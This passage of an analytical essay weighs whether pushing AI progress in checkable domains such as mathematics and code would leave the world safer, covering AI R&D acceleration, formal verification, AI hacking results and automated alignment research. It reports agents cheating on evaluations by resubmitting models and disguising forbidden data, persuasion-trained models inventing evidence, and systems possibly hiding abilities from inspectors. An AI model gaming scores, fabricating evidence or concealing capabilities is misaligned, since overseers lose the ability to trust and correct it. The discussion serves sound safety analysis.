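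Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a very large gap between such tests and daily work. Inside Google, AI agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 9 minutes. At OpenAI the figure is 16 minutes, after Naam's adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. (An 80% success rate is a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%, but these estimates use 80% as well.)

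Performance on real work is improving too. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours by themselves in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI had reported earlier that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August.

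None of this measures how much faster AI itself is improving. METR spent 11 weeks trying to find out, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.) Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

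METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to the use of AI, but thought other causes had mattered a good deal in late 2025.

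METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

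Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI was writing most of its production code, but that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment.

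By the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had announced Argon for Google, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International. He may have had newer models in mind. AI could also contribute a lot without visibly speeding up progress. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress would slow without extra help, and AI may have supplied the help that kept it steady.

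Staff at AI companies report much larger effects than the indices show. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

Self-reports like this are hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that an earlier claim of a fourfold gain could mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without it. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. The amount of code produced is also a poor guide. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much per person in the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this almost certainly an overstatement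 of the real gain.

By Amdahl's law, making staff 12 times as fast could still only double the speed of research. Suppose that people's work takes up 55% of a research project's time, and waiting for experiments takes up the other 45%. If people become 12 times as fast and the experiments take as long as before, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.45 + 0.55/12), or about 2. Making people 1,000 times as fast would raise the project's speedup only to about 2.2.

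The figures are made up, and AI can also shorten the experiments, as AlphaEvolve did. But the figures show why the supply of computing power for experiments might limit the acceleration. METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck within the next 12 months, in compute or anything else, though it had changed its mind about this several times as it got more information.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan's account helps explain why automated research could matter so much, since an AI that found better methods would make little difference if nearly all progress came from bigger training runs. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because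 researchers need it to discover which methods work.

AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, plausibly by a factor of about two, although the strongest evidence for that figure is secret. That factor may not hold at other companies. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it may overstate how much faster AI is improving at work that is hard to grade.

### Choosing directions and judging results

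A program can measure whether a change makes code faster or lowers a model's loss, but it can't readily check whether a line of research is worth starting or which of 40 results is the important one. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such choices because nobody knows for months whether they were good. A system can try thousands of small code changes in a day, but if testing a research direction takes six months, a hundred teams would need 50 years to produce 10,000 examples.

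METR's update included some work of this kind. Models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reports that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, a serious handicap for a system meant to judge research.

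OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on average, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Models that do equally well on questions with definite answers can therefore differ a lot in less tidy work, which suggests that progress in checkable domains is a poor predictor of progress elsewhere. Two versions of Claude did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

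Work that looks checkable can also pass a test without being finished. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a popular benchmark.

OpenAI's agents do not always do best where checking is easiest. By OpenAI's figures, they succeed at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code to run finished models efficiently, even though a program can test that code quite well. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives their success rates for broader categories as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

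This may be partly because a message to colleagues can be good enough without being perfect, whereas code for a large system has to fit thousands of other parts. Whether AI can do a task seems to depend only partly on whether a program *could* grade it. It probably also depends on how much background knowledge the task requires and how serious a mistake would be.

People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue, according to the company's September account, quoted in Fortune (2026). Even when agents successfully completed tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of those tasks needed at least one human intervention.

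Poor judgement matters less when ideas can be tested quickly and at little expense. Suppose that one in five of an experienced researcher's ideas works, but only one in 50 of an AI's. The AI could find as many good ideas as the researcher by testing ten times as many. It could do this with small models, where a test may take an hour, but not with full training runs, which are too expensive to repeat that often. Ideas that work in small models sometimes fail in large ones, so somebody still has to choose which ideas to test at full scale.

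### Would a system without models of humans help as much?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns general language models, which have read the research literature and can talk to the people they work with. METR learned from Anthropic that AI speeds up research there mainly by assisting people, much less by working alone. An assistant has to understand incomplete requests, guess what the researcher wants, and explain what it did. A system without a model of humans would be bad at all of these, so it would probably contribute much less to AI research than Claude does.

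Even AlphaEvolve relies on what Gemini learned from human code, because random changes to a long program would nearly always break it. Although AlphaEvolve's evaluator contains almost no information about people, the model that proposes the changes was trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

Still, a system trained without human text can improve some parts of AI. One example is AlphaTensor, which DeepMind presented in 2022. It built on AlphaZero and treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a single-player game. Some of the methods it found needed fewer multiplications than any previously known, and others ran 10 to 20% faster than standard methods on particular chips. Matrix multiplication takes up much of a neural network's computing time, so a result like this could help anyone who trains one, including a company building a persuasive chatbot.

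A system trained purely by self-play on machine-checkable tasks could only work on problems that somebody had already written down precisely. It could make a given calculation faster, but it couldn't read a paper on a rival method or notice that the team was working on the wrong problem. Those parts of research would take as long as before, so by Amdahl's law the overall speedup would be fairly small.

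A simple model shows what this would mean for the fourth premise. Suppose a powerful checkable-domain system arrives in year T, and general AI would arrive in year G without its help. From year T onwards, the system makes AI research m times as fast. General AI then arrives in year

T + (G − T)/m

Suppose G is year 10 and extra effort brings the checkable system forward from year 6 to year 4. The table gives the results for three values of m.

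| Speed-up of AI research (m) | General AI arrives, without the extra effort | General AI arrives, with the extra effort | Change in the gap between the two systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Year 9.6 | Year 9.5 | From 3.6 years to 5.5 |
| 2 | Year 8 | Year 7 | From 2 years to 3 |
| 10 | Year 6.4 | Year 4.6 | From 0.4 years to 0.6 |

The gap between the two systems widens in every row, so the fourth premise holds as stated. But with a tenfold speed-up, general AI arrives almost two years earlier and the gap grows by only about ten weeks. With a speed-up of 1.1, general AI arrives about two months earlier and the gap grows by nearly two years, which is much closer to what the proposal's supporters want.

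The premise is therefore most secure for a system like AlphaTensor, which does little to speed up AI research. The usefulness of such systems is also most in doubt under the third premise. The most capable systems in checkable domains are currently general language models. The calculation does not apply to them, because the model that proves the theorems can already talk to people and there is no gap to widen.

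## Would advancing checkable domains first leave the world safer?

The fifth premise is that the theorems, programs and designs from checkable domains protect people more than they endanger them. This depends on when they arrive as well as how useful they are, since secure software for hospitals helps much less if it comes after AI that can break into hospital systems.

### A timing model

The following model is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Suppose that people will have certain protections in use by date P, and that dangerous general AI will arrive at a later date D. In between, they have D − P to prepare with the protections already working. An extra push on checkable domains brings the protections forward by a months and the dangerous AI forward by d months. The time to prepare becomes

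(D − d) − (P − a) = (D − P) + (a − d)

so it changes by a − d. If a is 12 and d is 4, people gain eight months. If a is 12 and d is 15, they lose three, even though they get the protections a year early.

Judging a project only by its useful products leaves out how much it speeds up the development of general AI. That effect may be large, because the best systems in mathematics and programming are general language models that also help to build their successors.

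Protections make the world safer only if people use them, so a security patch that nobody installs doesn't help. They also have to match the danger, and secure software would do little against a chatbot that talks people into things.

### Proving that software is safe

Checkable work probably has the most to offer defenders in software security. Ordinary testing catches only the errors that the tests trigger. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a trillion of them every second for a year would cover about one in 10¹⁹ of them.

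*Formal verification* covers every possible input by using a machine-checked proof that the program meets a written specification. On 22 October 2026, a team at Anthropic announced that it had checked more than 100 open-source software libraries. Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that formal verification had exposed bugs that went unnoticed for years "despite trillions of test runs".

Human experts can't work on this scale. In 2024 the foundation that maintains PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, arranged its first big security audit in over a decade. A French security firm spent two months on it, with German public funding. According to PHP Architect's *PHP Security in 2025* (2025), the firm examined only the most critical parts because reviewing all the code would have taken years. The security company Wiz says in OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década en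 el lenguaje* (2026) that one of its researchers, using recent AI models, did in a week what would have taken a large team months.

A proof shows only that the specification is met, however, and the specification may be flawed. If a specification requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a proof checker will confirm this. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A harmless version of this problem occurred when Harmonic's system Aristotle solved the easiest reading of Erdős's question.

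The checker can't detect such an omission because it tests only against the specification. A system without a human model would also struggle to detect it, since it would have to guess what the specification's author wanted. People, or general language models, would still have to write the specifications and look for what they leave out. This takes a minute for a sorting program but could be most of the work of building a hospital's records system.

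### Hacking is checkable too

A program can check whether an attack has broken into a server about as easily as it can check whether a proof is valid, so developers can train models to hack much as they train them to prove theorems. Models have also gained the two skills together. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test.

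The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network with no deliberate weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 full attempts, as Fakti reports in *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* (2026). It needed just over five hours and about $50. The network had no human defenders, the model's usual safeguards were off, and a technical error gave it more access than the institute intended. The institute still called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026), and thinks that models anyone can download may have similar skills in 2027.

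An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed this test but had already helped to find two serious flaws in PHP. If PHP runs out of memory during a web request, it stops and runs its clean-up code, which treats half-built data as complete. If the right data is in place, an attacker can then make the server run any code, as Tom's Hardware explains in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). PHP's maintainers had known about the problem for two years but did not treat it as urgent because no attacker could use it, or "at least, not a human one", as a Wiz researcher puts it in The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

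On 30 July 2026, OpenAI invited the security firm Calif to join Patch the Planet, a programme that gives researchers access to OpenAI's models to find flaws in open-source software. According to OKDiario, Calif found several ways to attack PHP on 1 August and reported the first flaw on 11 August, Wiz independently found that flaw on 19 August, and the maintainers released a fix on 21 October.

It took 2 days to find the flaws in PHP and another 81 to release a fix, so an AI that found them instantly would have brought the fix forward by only 2 days. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, and any change to PHP has to work with other people's extensions. Even after the fix came out, Tom's Hardware reports, 73% of PHP installations were running old versions that no longer receive official fixes, though volunteers wrote patches for some of those versions.

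The details leaked two days before the planned release, and Amazon detected attempted attacks before the public announcement, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026). Attackers later made millions of attempts. But about three weeks after the fix, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The attack was hard to carry out in practice, partly because the attacker had to know exactly which version of PHP the server was running. Cloudflare, a large internet company, had also begun blocking the attacks about nine hours before the announcement.

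In this case AI seems to have helped defenders more than attackers, mainly because people who meant to report the flaws found them first. That was partly luck, because a criminal group with similar models could probably have found one of the flaws too and kept it secret. Two teams found that same flaw within three weeks of each other.

In the long run, defenders have an advantage. An old program contains a limited number of flaws, and each repair removes one for everybody who installs it. The next few years could be much worse. Suppose AI finds 10,000 serious flaws in a year and maintainers can repair 2,000. The other 8,000 are open to anyone with a similar model. Whether advancing checkable domains first makes software safer therefore depends much more on how fast people can repair flaws and install the fixes than on how fast AI can find the flaws.

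### Taking out the hacking

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to make a model worse at hacking while preserving its programming skill. During development of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it found that hacking material had become mixed into a middle stage of training and the reinforcement learning environments, according to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept general coding.

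The filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar unfiltered version, The Indian Express reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered model still did better than Moonshot's previous model. Much of its remaining hacking skill presumably comes from general programming ability, which no filter can remove without making the model less useful.

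Moonshot also released the model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power could try to train the missing skill back in. The company argues that open models improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old, neglected systems. This is reasonable, and PHP is a good example of such a system. But a model has to be able to find flaws to help repair them, so the argument also supports leaving some of the hacking skill in.

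### Technology without alignment

Even if the products of checkable domains favoured defenders, they might not help make AI itself safer. Hubinger compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, and STEM AI was the only one whose systems could not be used for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. STEM AI could therefore create what Hubinger calls a vulnerable world, in which new technology makes advanced AI much easier to build but no more likely to be aligned. In the timing model, d would be large, and a would be zero for the protection that matters most.

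Hubinger mentions two ways such a system might still make the world safer. Developers could aim it at technology that might help with alignment, such as *whole-brain emulation* (running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer), though Hubinger is unsure whether this is possible or would help. Alternatively, the system could put its developer so far ahead that the developer could invest heavily in aligning more general systems. Such a lead looks unlikely at the moment, since Anthropic and OpenAI proved the same famous conjecture in the same month.

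In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant raise a similar difficulty. Developers with a system that could prove any theorem, or manufacture things atom by atom, would still have to work out how to get from there to a good future. Such power doesn't guarantee that people will use it in line with their own values. Kumar and Garrabrant connect this to a worry raised by Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, that philosophy will fall behind the fields whose answers a machine can check. For example, a program might confirm that a simulated brain behaves just like the original without being able to determine whether it would be wrong to switch the simulation off.

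Dai's worry also applies to ordinary AI development, because general models are easiest to improve where answers can be checked. But a general model can at least discuss ethics with people. A system that knew nothing about people would speed up technological progress and leave humans to do all the philosophy in less time.

### Can AI do the alignment research?

General language models can already do some of the work that Hubinger thought STEM AI would leave undone. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and hallucination, one at a time. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour, and used the score to choose its next idea. It could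 repeat this for up to 48 hours.

On each test, the score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five tests, so neglecting one test lowers the score more than it would lower an ordinary average. If a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two tests and 0.1 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is only 0.4.

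The agents reduced all ten failures, and their best methods also worked on a test they had not practised on and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers had also proposed methods, and the agents beat the best of these in every case, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

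Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Some agents also tried to disguise forbidden training data.

In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It used only about 2,400 training examples to raise the early version's score to 65% on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

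This is good evidence that practice on measurable tasks can produce useful alignment work, although many of the tests use a language model as the judge, which makes them looser than a proof checker. Hubinger's objection to STEM AI still holds for a system without a human model, because an agent has to know what flattery and deception are to reduce them.

It also isn't clear how far these results extend beyond failures that people can already measure. At half an hour per experiment, an agent can run 96 in 48 hours. If a failure appears only after a model has worked on a project for a week, the same agent could run only 52 experiments a year. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

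People would at least notice slow progress. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, describes a worse possibility, in which AI agents produce convincing alignment research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. The developers would then go ahead with a dangerous system, believing they had made it safe.

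Detecting such errors takes judgement, and models have so far done badly at judging safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Models were then asked to pick the better proposal in each of the 92 pairs in which one was clearly better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human.

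Random guessing would score 50%, with a standard error of √(0.25/92), or about 5 points, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models at general agent tasks, also scored near chance.

On the forum LessWrong, readers of *TASTE* objected that the models used very little reasoning and couldn't search the web, and that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. Models might do better with more effort, or if they could discuss the proposals with each other as the researchers did. Still, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not good judges of safety research, despite being strong at other kinds of work.

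Studies of research in general point the same way:

- In *SoundnessBench* (2026), models approved about 65% of the machine-learning proposals that experts considered unsound. Stricter instructions helped them catch about 85% of the unsound ones, but their overall accuracy score rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, so they were probably rejecting many good proposals too.
- Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had AI agents propose 415 small experiments. Model auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but the agents' favourites were not measurably better than whichever experiment they had written down first.
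- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The models took up similar tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches, and experts thought their ideas less likely to succeed.

Josh Clymer takes a more hopeful view in *Training AI to do alignment research*. He argues that developers could train agents on questions whose answers people can grade and have no strong feelings about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. If the agents learn to weigh evidence honestly on these questions, they may continue to do so on questions nobody can grade. Developers could check this by withholding all alignment research after 2020 from the agents and seeing how much they rediscover.

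One commenter replied that long research projects are hard to train on because useful feedback is rare. Others disagreed about whether AI needs good judgement to be useful. One of them thought that agents that could do a week's routine work, but had no interesting ideas, might speed up safety research by five to ten times. By Amdahl's law, a fivefold speed-up requires automating at least 80% of the work, and a tenfold one at least 90%. That much automation might be realistic if safety research is mostly experiments like Chen and colleagues', but much less so if the main difficulty is knowing what to look for.

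AI therefore seems likely to bring forward remedies for known, measurable failures considerably, and remedies for unknown ones much less. Developers who most fear failures that nobody has thought to measure should use a small value of *a*.

### What extra effort would change

AI companies already invest heavily in mathematics and code. *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after thousands of its agents had worked in parallel for 88 hours. A charity or government that wants to advance checkable domains therefore has to ask what its own money would add.

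Suppose companies spend $20 billion a year on making models better at mathematics and code, and a foundation adds $100 million, an increase of 0.5%. If progress were proportional to spending, a system due in four years would arrive about a week early. Both a and d would be close to zero, and the foundation would have paid for something that was going to happen anyway.

The same money could go much further in places that companies neglect, such as the PHP Foundation, which has only one full-time employee. Ten more maintainers could get repairs to millions of websites weeks or months sooner, without making any language model more capable. Funders could also pay people to write specifications for important software, support old versions, or help hospitals install patches. Each of these raises *a* with almost no effect on *d*.

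Alignment research is another option. In *Import AI 461* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discusses Sequent, a new non-profit whose founders think alignment is not on track. Clark argues that better alignment techniques are needed before AI systems start to build their successors. He also values Sequent's independence because the group could raise the alarm if a leading company did something dangerous.

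An unusual system, such as a theorem prover trained from random weights, is a harder case. Few companies are working on one, so extra money could bring it noticeably sooner, but nobody knows whether it would become capable enough to produce the protections.

### Restraint

Developers can also gain time by leaving things out, which makes d negative in the timing model. If this restraint delays dangerous AI by three months and brings no protections forward, people still gain three months.

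Not training models to persuade people is probably the easiest way to put checkable domains first. A model can write code, explain chemistry and find security flaws without this training, so a company gives up little apart from sales and campaign work. The benefit is limited, because much of a chatbot's persuasiveness comes from the number of facts it can produce. But persuasion training taught Wei and colleagues' prosecutor models to invent evidence, which is reason enough to avoid it. A company can do this alone, and its own products will be safer even if competitors keep training their models to persuade.

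Filtering human data out of training goes further, but a company that removed most human writing would probably fall behind. It could instead remove just the material most useful for manipulation, such as sales scripts and guides to persuasion. Moonshot's experience suggests that the model would lose some of the skill but keep most of it, since a model can learn a lot about persuasion from ordinary conversations and novels.

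*Thoughts on Human Models* contains an argument that AI should model people either very well or not at all, because a poor model of what people want may be enough to manipulate them but not enough to serve them. This is a fair point about a system that acts on its own. It has less force for a chatbot, where a small drop in persuasiveness could protect some users without making the system misunderstand the rest.

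Restraint on persuasion and funding for repairs both look better than general funding for mathematics and code. The case for them doesn't depend on an estimate of how quickly one kind of AI progress leads to another, which is the most uncertain number in the argument.

### The mathematicians' objection

Many mathematicians disagree that mathematics is a harmless place to advance AI. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in the subject, object to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mathematicians valued the famous problems mainly because solving one used to require new ideas, which other people could then study, simplify and teach.

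Goodhart's law applies here too. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but a company that optimises for checked theorems may produce many that nobody understands. The medallists also complain that companies rush to announce results without writing them up properly or crediting earlier work. They fear that students will lose the problems they once learned from.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects these objections to look weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen points out that mathematicians have changed their idea of a proof before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Interpreting what an AI produces may take a whole community, as that proof did.

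Who is right matters a good deal for the safety argument, because people need to understand a specification to see what it leaves out, and a new method to judge whether an attacker could use it. If AI produces results faster than people can absorb them, they may get more proofs without much more protection. The declaration's signatories don't oppose AI in mathematics and think it could improve real understanding. But that would require companies to spend time on explanation, which a proof checker doesn't reward.

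### Who would keep the system in its domain?

If a developer builds a system that is superb at physics and ignorant of people, someone then has to keep it ignorant of people. The developer could probably earn more by teaching it to talk to customers, and a fairly small amount of human data might be enough to start with, as it was in Overcooked. Even if the developer held back, a competitor that copied its methods might train its own system on human data.

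Hubinger saw great value in scientific work, which might make it easier for a developer to hold back from building AI that models humans. But a cure can take years to reach the market, while an assistant brings in subscriptions from the first month. The developer could also do both, selling an assistant while continuing its work in physics.

Companies have so far preferred to release general systems and add safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for AI self-improvement, in an assessment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It still released the model, with stronger protections against misuse, and did not limit it to a narrow field.

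A government that pays for a scientific system, or supplies its computing power, could use the contract to forbid training it on human conversations, releasing its weights or using it to design general AI. Governments are also beginning to regulate particular abilities. China's draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws, according to The Indian Express. But export controls don't stop anyone from building such tools at home, and a government with a powerful scientific system would have its own reasons to want a more general one.

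A contract like this would also need inspectors. They could test each version of the system for skill with people, much as the AI Security Institute tests for hacking. But a system might hide this skill, so they would need to see the training data too, for as long as anyone was still training the system.
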